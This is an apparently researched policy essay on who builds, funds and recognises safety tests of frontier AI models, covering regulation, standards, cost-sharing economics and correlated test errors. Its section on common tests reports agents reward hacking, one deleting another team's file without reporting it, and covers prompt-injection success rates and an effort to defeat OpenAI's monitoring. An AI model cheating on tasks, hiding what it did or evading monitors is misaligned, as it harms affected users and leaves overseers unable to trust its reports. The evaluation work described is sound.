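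Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee recommended independent evaluation by embedded evaluators, and suggested that companies training their models offshore could comply by relying on the network of AI safety institutes and similar bodies. This offshore route would be the normal one, since developers build most of the leading models in the United States and China. If Parliament adopted the suggestion, Australian law would explicitly give effect to another institute's tests.

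The Network is not ready for that role, because its members do not certify models and institutes such as AISI can access models only if developers agree. An institute's test report would also cover only part of what the committee wants from embedded evaluators. Australia would need to specify which tests count, for which version of a model, and what happens when the result is bad.

Australia could avoid some of these problems by treating foreign tests as evidence. Its regulator might require a developer to let AISI share its full report and logs, then have Australia's own institute check them. The regulator could order further tests where there were gaps. Australia's institute has run models in two of the joint exercises, so it is better placed to check this work than a member that has only supplied translations or reviews.

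In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) studied the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, counting the EU as one. At the end of July, only the EU legally required model developers to carry out evaluations. Only 22% of the provisions they found were in binding law, and almost none of the evaluation bodies had the power to act on their findings. Many governments have therefore built some capacity to receive foreign test results but have no legal means of responding to them.

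### Voluntary commitments in the United States

The US government has no such duty either. Thompson Coburn's *Illinois's New Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains that federal policy favours voluntary, industry-led measures, and that NIST writes standards but does not enforce them. CAISI's testing agreements with five developers fit this approach, since no company has to pass a CAISI test before selling a model. A good result on a CAISI test would not satisfy the framework or audit duties in any of the three states.

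The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary, but it now has deadlines. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may begin work before they know the standards they will apply. A developer could later use the same auditor to comply with Illinois law if the auditor met that state's conditions on competence and independence.

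Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a growing conflict between state and federal policy. President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025, just before New York enacted its law. The order aimed to override state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Congress could override the states by passing a law, and it has several AI bills before it, including the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills.

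If Congress passed one of these bills without expressly displacing state law, the states' provisions on equivalent federal rules would determine how much duplicate work developers could avoid. Those provisions would hardly matter if Congress did displace state law. California and New York could accept a sufficiently strict federal reporting rule to satisfy only their reporting duties, while Illinois would also check whether federal rules required audits. The states can designate federal guidance as well as statutes, so Congress does not have to act first. The accord's minimum standards might qualify in California or New York if a federal agency issued them as guidance and included strict enough incident reporting.

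### Formal standards and accreditation

A common practice becomes a formal standard when a committee of experts agrees on a text and a recognised body approves it. The best-known such bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO reviews its standards every five years, according to *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025). An accreditation body inspects a laboratory's staff, equipment and procedures to confirm that it is competent to run particular tests, which a standard for a test does not establish. Accreditation gives a regulator that has never visited the laboratory some reason to trust its results.

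Lawmakers can give legal weight to a standard. In the EU, the Commission can publish a reference to a "harmonised standard", after which the law presumes that a company following the standard complies with the duties it covers. No harmonised standard yet provides this presumption for evaluations of frontier models. Christoph reports that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been working mainly on AI systems for high-risk uses, such as those that affect people's safety or rights. He calls the code of practice a bridge until suitable standards exist.

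Parts of an accreditation system are starting to appear. The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for an outside evaluator's independence, access and transparency. Researchers at RAND have proposed an EU task force on evaluation standards, which would ask whether a test is sound in its own setting, whether its results hold outside it, and whether others can reproduce the test and use it elsewhere. Christoph proposes adding a light form of accreditation that a new evaluator could complete within six months.

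Some parts of AI testing will be easier to standardize than others. A five-year review cycle is far too slow for token limits, since the limit that seemed ample in the Network's 2025 exercise would have been far too low for Zero Energy in 2026. Rules on evaluators' competence, conflicts of interest and reporting should last longer. An accreditation body could check that evaluators follow those rules, while tasks and limits are set in guidance that experts revise more often.

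Existing international standards also treat risk differently from developers' frameworks. Ziosi and colleagues compared the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with standards including ISO 31000, which covers risk management in general, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies it to AI. Under these standards, a risk depends on how bad an outcome would be and how likely it is, while a framework's capability threshold usually describes only what a model can do.

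A capability threshold and an ISO-style risk assessment can lead to different decisions. Suppose two models give a novice equal help with a pathogen, but one is offered only to a hundred vetted laboratories while anyone can download the other. Both cross the same capability threshold. An ISO-style assessment would also consider how many people could misuse each model, and would probably rate the second as far more dangerous.

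The standards also cover several steps that the frameworks often leave unclear. Under the standards, a company should justify its thresholds, search systematically for risks not already on its list, and assess the risk that remains after it adds safeguards. It should also make top managers accountable for risk, have a separate body oversee them, and provide enough staff and money for the work. The frameworks include things that the general standards lack, such as dangerous-capability thresholds and outside stress tests. A developer that cited ISO 31000 in its California framework would therefore have a good structure for managing risk, but the standard does not specify which dangerous capabilities to test.

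### Whether the strictest market sets the rules

Many people argue that companies will follow the strictest large market's rules everywhere because running separate systems costs too much. People call this the "Brussels effect" when the market is the EU. Data protection is the usual example, since many companies rebuilt their data systems to comply with European law and then had little reason to keep a weaker system elsewhere.

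Schwab and colleagues cite opposing views on whether AI companies will apply European requirements worldwide. Christoph argues that AI compliance is easier to divide by market, since a company can sell the same model everywhere but give detailed documents to European customers and only the minimum to others. Iradukunda argued in 2025 that signatories would treat the code as a global baseline, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and adapting the model for each market would cost too much.

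EU rules are more likely to affect some parts of a developer's work worldwide than others. Training a separate model for Europe would be expensive, so a change to the model's training will probably reach customers everywhere. An evaluation of a given version is also useful wherever the developer sells that version. Filters, access rules and published reports are easier to vary by country. The EU treats what companies send to the AI Office as confidential, so an Australian regulator, for example, may never see a thorough report submitted there. Companies can also refuse to sign the EU's code of practice, as Meta did in 2025.

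American state laws spread differently, with legislators in New York and Illinois copying another state's text. New York reduced its penalties to do so. California had drawn on voluntary practice, and SB 53's findings note that major developers had already made published frameworks an "industry best practice". Much of what the states now require therefore began with the companies. The claim that one strict market sets the world's rules is too strong, though it is more convincing for the tests that companies run than for what they disclose or when they must act on a result.

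Christoph's proposal would make European tests easier to use abroad. Every evaluation report would include a standard summary of the test conditions, statistical methods and hazards covered. A regulator in Tokyo could then decide whether the test met Japan's needs without commissioning another. This would be far easier to negotiate than mutual recognition because governments would not have to agree on what counts as safe or accept one another's verdicts.

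### China's position

China does not belong to the Network, the group of institutes that compare their testing methods, and no known agreement makes Chinese safety tests count in member countries or the reverse. Since 2023, China has required security assessments for public generative AI services that could influence public opinion. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, issued the same year, called for a testing and assessment system based on levels of risk.

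Some Chinese experts want closer technical links. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) calls for countries to coordinate safety evaluations to produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence", and to coordinate checks on whether developers keep their commitments. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led the project for the World Internet Conference, with contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Tencent and the British Standards Institution. The report states that it does not represent any country's position, and its executive summary does not propose that governments accept one another's results.

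Other countries can still test many Chinese models without an agreement, because several leading Chinese developers publish their model weights. An institute can download these models and evaluate them itself, much as Network members did with open models in their joint exercises. To test a closed model before release or with its safeguards off, a foreign institute would need the developer's cooperation. Chinese and Western experts also already sit on the joint ISO and IEC committee for AI. If that committee produced a common reporting standard, each side could understand the other's tests, even if neither was willing to rely on them.

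## Why developers and governments leave testing to others

Laws that accept existing tests are useful only once somebody has built the tests, and the easier a test is to borrow, the more tempting it is to wait for someone else to build it. Borrowers are free-riding if they benefit from testing that others pay for and contribute nothing to it, but some do contribute. Kenya's institute, for example, ran no models in the Network's joint exercises but wrote tasks and reviewed answers.

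### A reusable test as a public good

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that its owner can't easily keep others from using. A published safety test comes close, because building it can account for most of the expense. AISI needed a security company's help to build the simulated network for Zero Energy, but 12 runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 come to about $2,000. If AISI shared the network, another institute would pay little more than the cost of its own runs.

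A group gains from a test whenever the total benefit to its members exceeds the cost of building it, but a member that would have to pay the whole cost compares it with its own benefit alone. Suppose a test costs $4 million to build and is worth $1 million to each of ten institutes. The test is worth $10 million in total, but any institute that built it alone would lose $3 million, so nobody builds it. If they split the cost equally, each would pay $400,000 and gain $600,000 overall.

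A developer also gains less from a safety test than society does. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that companies underinvest in preventing harm to people who aren't their customers, because that harm affects the company less than it affects society. For example, a test that helps prevent an engineered pandemic mostly benefits people who have never bought anything from the developer. Customers also can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, so they may not pay more for a well-tested one.

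### The volunteer's dilemma

If a safety test is worth more to each developer or government than it costs to build, any one of them would gain by building it alone, but would gain more if another built it. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma, after a 1985 paper by Andreas Diekmann.

In the simplest version, n identical parties decide at the same time, without consulting one another, and each builds the test with probability p. A party that builds gets b − c for certain. A party that waits gets b if at least one of the other n − 1 parties builds, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)^(n−1). In the symmetric equilibrium, where everyone uses the same p, building and waiting must be equally attractive:

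b − c = b × [1 − (1 − p)^(n−1)]

This simplifies to (1 − p)^(n−1) = c/b. The chance that all n parties wait is (1 − p)^n, which equals (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). The table shows the results for a test that costs half what it is worth to each party.

| Parties | Chance that a given party builds | Chance that nobody builds | Chance that two or more build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 5 | 16% | 42% | 18% |
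| 10 | 7% | 46% | 17% |

A test that ten parties could use is worth five times as much in total as one that two could use, but it is less likely to be built. As the number of parties n grows, the chance that nobody builds the test approaches c/b, which is 50% here. Each party's expected gain is b − c regardless of n, the same as if it ignored the others and built the test itself. The losses from missing and duplicate tests cancel out everything the parties could have saved by sharing.

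The game also has equilibria in which one party builds the test and all the others wait. The group then always gets exactly one test, but the parties need some way to decide who builds it.

AI testing differs from this model in several ways, some of which make a missing test less likely. The parties aren't identical, and they can talk to each other. Britain's AISI has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, so other institutes can reasonably expect it to build an expensive cyber test, and the Network gives them a place to ask whether it will. This arrangement works well as long as the British government maintains AISI's budget.

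One test is also not enough. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make results informative beyond the settings testers tried. Some of the duplication in the table's last column would therefore be useful, especially if a second test of the same danger catches an error in the first.

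Tests also become less useful over time, sometimes because people share them and models learn the published questions in training. One evaluator told Axios that responsibly testing whether models can exploit serious unpublished software flaws would mean buying information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. A flaw like that loses most of its value as a test once the software's maker fixes it. The owner of such a test has good reason to restrict it to a few trusted institutes. The owner can then charge for access, which helps with funding, but countries outside the group can't use the test.

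### Learning from other people's experiments

Both models assume that everyone knows the test will work. But a new testing method is an experiment, and a developer or institute can learn from someone else's without running its own. In *Strategic Experimentation* (1999), Patrick Bolton and Christopher Harris modeled people who repeatedly choose between a safe option with a known payoff and a risky one with an unknown payoff, and who can all see each other's results.

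Bolton and Harris found two opposing effects. People experiment less because they can learn from others' experiments instead. But a successful experiment encourages others to try the risky option, and their results then teach the first experimenter more. This encouragement effect makes people experiment more than they would if nobody were going to build on their results, though still less than would be best for the group. AISI can benefit in the same way from giving away Inspect, because it can use tests that others write with the software.

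The leading developers measure biological danger against different baselines, and each defines the threshold for automated AI research in terms of its own staff. If free-riding were the only problem, we might expect everyone to copy the same few tests. *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (2015), by Steven Callander and Bård Harstad, offers one explanation of how there can be both too few experiments and too much variety.

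In their model, districts with different preferences choose whether to experiment and which policy to try. A neighbour's experiment is more useful to a district if the policy is close to what the district would want for itself. The districts would do best as a group by trying similar policies, so that all could use the results. But a district that tries something its neighbour likes gives the neighbour a reason to wait for the results instead of experimenting. To discourage this free-riding, each district moves its policy further from what its neighbour wants, which makes the results less useful to everyone.

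There is no good evidence that AI companies choose incompatible thresholds for this reason. A simpler explanation is that Google knows how its own researchers work and would rather not share that information with OpenAI. Either way, neither company can reuse the other's test, so the effect on costs is the same.

Callander and Harstad also found a possible remedy, in which a central government lets the districts experiment first and harmonises their policies afterwards. Each district wants its policy to become the common one, so it has a reason to experiment and to try something others could accept. The Network or the planned Standards Authority could copy this by announcing that in a year it will adopt the best available method for, say, testing safeguards against biological misuse. This would motivate outsiders only if they expected a fair contest, and the contest would be hard to make fair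 if the authority's three founders were judging their own entries.

### Reasons to test anyway

Developers and AISI do a great deal of testing, so free-riding can't fully explain their behavior. One reason they test is the know-how they gain. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) note in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that interpreting a result accurately can require extensive knowledge of how the test was developed. Developers also need results during training, while they can still change the model, so they can't wait for an outside institute to publish.

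Building a test early can also give the builder influence over the eventual standard. NIST's guide became a basis for the Network's first best-practice document, and California turned the companies' habit of publishing frameworks into a legal duty. According to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026), Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, has argued that the leading companies' calls for stricter safety could let them set the rules for everyone else and keep their lead. A company that hopes to write the standard may build a test that is useful but also suits its own interests.

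Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, emphasises reputation as the incentive for companies to adopt responsible practices. When candidates join Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, other companies "become much more interested" in the practice. His evidence is his own recruiting experience, and he has an obvious interest in people believing the claim, but it is plausible for practices that candidates can see, such as publishing a safety framework. Candidates would find it much harder to tell whether a company's biology tests are any good.

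Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. An outside evaluator can see this material and publish conclusions about it, so a careful company has a reputational reason to pay for a test it could have run more cheaply itself.

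Developers share part of their reputation with the whole industry, though. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) discusses the damage that an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident would do to every developer. A company that prevents such an accident also protects its rivals' reputations, and they pay nothing for the protection.

Liability can encourage or discourage testing. A company that expects to pay for the damage its model causes has a good reason to look for dangers. That reason weakens if the damages could exceed everything the company owns, because it can't lose more than that. A bad test result in the company's files, like a written warning from a rival, could also help convince a court that the company knew about a danger.

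Finally, acting on test results takes time and computing power. OpenAI acknowledges in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements slow its releases. Its new monitoring of models adds about 20% to computing costs, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. A competitor that skips these steps can release sooner. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, OpenAI has proposed that all leading developers prove their safeguards adequate before passing each new capability threshold, so that careful companies aren't put at a commercial disadvantage.

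### Safeguards that depend on competitors

Two leading companies address this problem in their safety frameworks. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in a capability area if it can "rigorously confirm" that another company has developed or released a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

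Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this clause when the framework came out. The conditions are stricter than a brief description suggests, but they still let the least careful developer influence everyone else. Suppose three companies have equally capable models and two have OpenAI's clause. If the third releases its model with weak safeguards, the other two could lower theirs to just above that level, each arguing that criminals can already get the same help from the third company. Both must stay above the third company's level, so safeguards wouldn't fall forever, but that company would have set the minimum for all three.

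The clause also depends on testing, because OpenAI would have to test a rival's safeguards itself, or rely on someone who had, to confirm that they are weaker. A deal for OpenAI and Anthropic to test each other's models would have helped, and an evaluator that works with both, such as METR, could also help.

The framework's less conspicuous passage on reviewing safeguards may matter more. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including competitors' models and any public evidence about their safeguards. The framework does not apply the marginal-risk clause's conditions to this review, so a competitor's weak safeguards could affect an ordinary release decision without any public notice.

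OpenAI has been rewriting the framework, so the clause may change. However, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that the company was still applying it on 1 September 2026.

Anthropic's original policy consisted of unilateral commitments, co-founder Jared Kaplan said in Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*. The February 2026 rewrite separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic reasons that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this situation has not yet arisen.

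Anthropic promises to delay a "highly capable" model (one that crosses its threshold for automated AI research) in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

| | OpenAI's marginal-risk clause | Anthropic's promises to delay |
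|---|---|---|
| Default | Full safeguards | No promise to delay |
| What changes the default | Proof that a competitor is careless | Proof that Anthropic is well ahead, or that all close competitors are careful |
| Effect | OpenAI may lower its safeguards | Anthropic must delay until it has made a strong case for safety or matched its competitors |
| If the evidence is unclear | Full safeguards remain | Anthropic may delay but need not |

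The last row matters most because evidence about competitors is usually unclear. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Its promises to delay also lapse in a close race with one careless competitor, which is the case that worries people most. Its minimum protections against biological misuse don't depend on competitors, so this gap doesn't affect every risk.

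Anthropic must explain its decision if it goes ahead partly because others are also creating risk. When it judges industry-wide risk to be high, its risk report must compare its safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it did to encourage regulation. If the risk created by others played a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. GovAI notes that the company can use these reports to signal when it considers the industry's overall risk unacceptable.

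Askell and colleagues argue that companies are more likely to cooperate on safety if they have little to lose when others fail to reciprocate. Competitor clauses, which let a company relax its safety promises when its rivals are careless, reduce that loss. But they also weaken those promises just when the public most needs somebody to be careful. Better tests of competitors' safeguards would help by making it harder for a company to claim without evidence that a rival is careless.

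### Who pays for tests now

Anthropic acknowledged in September 2026 that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation. The money comes from very different places.

| Tester | Main source of money | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Accenture | Anthropic and Accenture itself | At least $1 billion from each over five years, if they invest as they expect |
| METR | Philanthropy and some public money | About $71 million in commitments over six months in 2026 |
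| AISI | British taxpayers | Roughly $80 million a year |
| CAISSI | American taxpayers | $10 million a year |

These figures aren't strictly comparable, because Accenture and Anthropic are describing an investment in capacity and METR's donors may spread their payments over several years. Even so, the Accenture plan averages $400 million a year, which is five times AISI's budget and 40 times CAISI's. None of the figures includes what developers spend on their own tests.

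METR's *Updates* lists the $71 million alongside pre-release tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and a three-week attempt to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring. That attempt found several new weaknesses. This work was useful to the developers, but donors and public bodies covered METR's costs. METR takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier AI companies, though it does use significant numbers of free tokens from the companies. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on the risk of losing control of AI.

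METR's rule protects its independence, but it also means that charities pay for expert safety reviews of some of the world's richest companies. If evaluators charged the companies directly, charities wouldn't have to pay, but the evaluators would be less independent, which is a worse problem. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the auditor that earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron and ignored signs of fraud there. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need "a viable business model" (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026).

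### Ways to share the cost

Voluntary cost-sharing has worked elsewhere. Koivula and Tlaie describe how more than 20 German entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after a fatal explosion at a brewery in 1865. It became the first TÜV, the kind of inspection body that now certifies cars and medical devices in Germany. But those entrepreneurs were paying to inspect their own boilers, which could have killed their own workers. An AI developer that joined a pool to fund safety testing would be paying partly for tests that protect strangers and help its rivals, so it would have more reason to stay out.

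A voluntary pool might also fall short of Anthropic's standard for external reviewers, who should not depend entirely on "Anthropic and similar companies continuing to work with them". Companies that disliked an evaluator's findings could leave the pool together. A compulsory levy avoids this if the companies paying it don't choose the evaluators. New York and Illinois already plan to charge large developers a share of their regulators' costs. A larger levy could pay for building tests, with each developer's share based on its revenue or the computing power it uses for training. Developers in other countries could still use any published tests without paying, though perhaps the levy would apply to them if they sold models in the country that imposed it.

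A mandate to test doesn't necessarily make developers share tests. If ten developers each built their own version of the $4 million test, they would spend $40 million on a test that might need to be built only once or twice. A better mandate would require an adequate result and let developers use an existing test to get it. Two American proposals could move in this direction. InfoCom reports that the FRONTIER Act would make developers submit new models to independent evaluators, and that senators from both parties are drafting a bill to let the Commerce Secretary subject models to safety tests before release.

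Public funding suits tests that everyone should be able to use, or that need classified information. But governments can also free-ride on one another. When AISI publishes a method, every other country benefits, but the British government has to justify the cost to British taxpayers. In return, Britain gets better access to models and a leading role in the Network. OpenAI has argued that global standards would help solve collective action problems and make up for differences in countries' technical capacity, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. An agreed standard would reduce duplication, but somebody would still have to pay for the tests that apply it.

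Insurance is a more unusual option. Trout proposes requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophic accidents, ideally through a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own. An insurer that covers all of them would pay for an accident at any of them, so it would have a reason to fund safety work that individual developers underfund. The mandate would bar companies from insuring themselves through a subsidiary. But insurance can make companies less careful, and insurers have sometimes set premiums too low to win customers. Trout works for an AI insurance company, although it did not fund the research.

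### The Oxford proposal for dividing the work

In a memo from Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, Thurnherr and colleagues describe four options for who should develop each test. A government institute can build the test itself, build it jointly with hired experts, pay outside groups to build it independently, or leave it to the AI companies.

The choice has two steps. The first is to find out who could build the test, given the expertise, money, classified information and access to models that it requires. The second is to choose among those candidates by speed and independence. If the best candidate has a conflict of interest, the government should ask whether it could detect a faulty test, and how long that would take. Thurnherr and colleagues apply the method to three examples:

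| Test | What it needs | Who should build it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced bioweapons | Rare skills, classified information and extensive access to the model | Government institutes, in-house |
| Whether unclassified help from a model would make biological weapons easier to develop, measured by an uplift study | Biological expertise but little special access | Several outside groups with public grants, and possibly AI companies too |
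| Whether attackers could misuse a model for hacking, using only ordinary access | Security expertise, mostly without secrets | Several outside groups with public grants, and possibly AI companies too |

A government would have to be able to verify the companies' tests. For the second example, Thurnherr and colleagues assume that development would be fairly cheap because it requires no lengthy technical work. That may be true of designing the study, but recruiting novices and supervising them in a laboratory could cost far more, and somebody has to pay for that each time an important new model comes out.

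In the volunteer's dilemma, a rule that names the volunteer can work better than a subsidy. Suppose ten parties would benefit from a safety test, and building it costs half of what it is worth to each of them. A grant covering half the cost for any party that builds the test would cut the chance that nobody builds it from 46% to 21%. If everyone instead expects AISI to build it, AISI is better off building it than going without, so the chance falls to zero. When the test costs more than it is worth to any single party, naming a volunteer is not enough, and the others also have to contribute money.

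The proposal could be applied across borders. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that institutes in countries with frontier developers might develop and run the most critical tests for institutes elsewhere. The United States would be the obvious choice, but its institute has little money and had stopped publishing its research by November 2026. The memo had warned that a government institute could become a "single point of failure" if it lost funding. It recommends building up a larger group of outside evaluators through grants, free computing power, accreditation and, for a few years, government cover for their legal liability. Some of its contributors worked for evaluators that could benefit from this support, including Apollo Research and SecureBio.

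The memo's most useful suggestion may be for governments to act as brokers between evaluators and developers. A government institute would negotiate how much access an evaluator gets, so the evaluator would depend less on staying on good terms with the company. If developers also paid a compulsory levy, they would fund tests without choosing who runs them.

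## What is gained and lost when everyone uses the same test

If everyone expects AISI to build a test, AISI builds it and everyone ends up using it, which makes their results much easier to compare. But every other user will also miss any danger that AISI's designers overlooked.

### What a common test makes comparable

On 1 December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how models from many developers do on the company's own safety tests. The tracker has 17 benchmarks, one of which measures how often an agent reward hacks, or cheats to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another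 team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
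| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Nobody could have compiled this table from different testers' figures. In July, AISI found cheating attempts in 12.6% of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs on its cyber tests and 7.8% of Claude Mythos Preview's, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). OpenAI's newer Sol model has a rate of 1.1% on Gray Swan's test, but the gap may come from the tests rather than the models. AISI counted forbidden or out-of-scope actions on hacking tasks, which may lead to more cheating than ordinary work does.

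Even a small difference in how a test is scored can change the results. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI judge marked the same answers from six models under 12 differently worded sets of instructions. The share of answers to copyright prompts that it marked as harmful varied by 39.6 percentage points. The safest and least safe models kept their places in the ranking, but those in the middle often swapped.

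Gray Swan's ranking is also most reliable for the models at the top and bottom. Claude Opus 5.5's cheating rate has a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%, so it almost certainly cheats less than Grok 4.7 on these tasks, but whether it cheats less than Gemini 4 Neon is much less certain. The order also changes with the hazard being tested. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Attackers succeeded against it within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

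Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself and keeps editorial control, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. But it also does business with the companies it ranks. *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026) announced $40 million of new investment and named Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of Gray Swan's products. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* adds Google DeepMind, xAI and ByteDance, and reports that Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

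The scores show no obvious favouritism toward clients. Google DeepMind and xAI, both clients, have the two worst results for cheating, and Nvidia came last on prompt injection even though it is developing 12 more benchmarks with Gray Swan. Clients may still benefit indirectly, because developers use Gray Swan's benchmarks before release and may have had the chance to fix the kinds of weakness that the public tests cover. Outsiders can't check how similar the private and public tests are, because Gray Swan doesn't publish the questions.

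### Why two clean results may be worth little more than one

Suppose two tests each miss a certain hazard with probability m. If their errors are independent, both miss it with probability m². If the errors have correlation r, the chance is higher. A miss is a yes-or-no event with variance m(1 − m), and the covariance of the two misses is the probability that both happen minus m². Correlation is covariance divided by variance, so:

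P(both miss) = m² + r × m(1 − m)

The table shows the results for two tests that each miss the hazard 20% of the time. The last column assumes that there was a 50% chance the hazard was present before testing, and that neither test gives false alarms.

| Correlation of errors | Chance that both tests miss the hazard | Chance that the hazard is present after two clean results |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 4% |
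| 0.5 | 12% | 11% |
| 1 | 20% | 17% |

A single clean result would already have lowered the chance from 50% to 17%, so a perfectly correlated second test adds nothing.

Suppose two tests each miss 20% of hazards, and their misses have a correlation of 0.5. A hazard that gets past one then has a 60% chance of getting past the other, so the two together miss 12%. A government would do better to pair one of them with an independent test that misses half of all hazards, because that pair would miss 10%. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) similarly argues that an AI tool for finding laboratory hazards can be valuable despite a mediocre score if it catches hazards that people overlook.

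An institute that could run only one test would sensibly reject the one that misses half of all hazards. If every institute reasons this way, they all choose the same test and have the same blind spots. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan with showing in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would.

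When two institutes run the same tasks, they may make different mistakes in running them, but they share any mistakes in the tasks themselves. A second run can expose a faulty parser, as it did in the Network's 2024 pilot, but not a hazard for which nobody wrote a task. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) found harms in an open-weight model's answers to non-English prompts that English benchmarks had missed. Ten institutes using one of those benchmarks could have agreed perfectly while missing the same harms, much as many aviation authorities shared an American mistake over the Boeing 737 MAX.

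Tests by different authors can also have the same gaps. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) examined 40 benchmarks and found that 26 gave agents only restricted tools. The benchmarks' definitions of harm came overwhelmingly from Western, English-speaking settings. None systematically measured whether an agent becomes less safe over a long interaction, so a model could pass several of these tests and still behave badly ten hours into a job.

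AI judges are another source of shared error. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. Ten such judges provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, according to the usual formula n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation. In up to 28% of comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only if the researchers ignored the shared errors.

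Switching to a better judge may not help much, since *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research in which more capable models made more correlated errors. Using another kind of judge may not help either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised judging model. These findings are only about judges. The correlation between two institutes' whole tests also depends on their tasks, so it could be much higher or lower than the correlation between their judges.

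### How a shared test wears out

When published test questions leak into training data, a model may memorise the answers to a biology test and look more dangerous than it is. Its developer may then spend money on unnecessary safeguards. Leakage from a safeguard test is worse, because the model may learn to refuse those exact prompts and look safer than it is.

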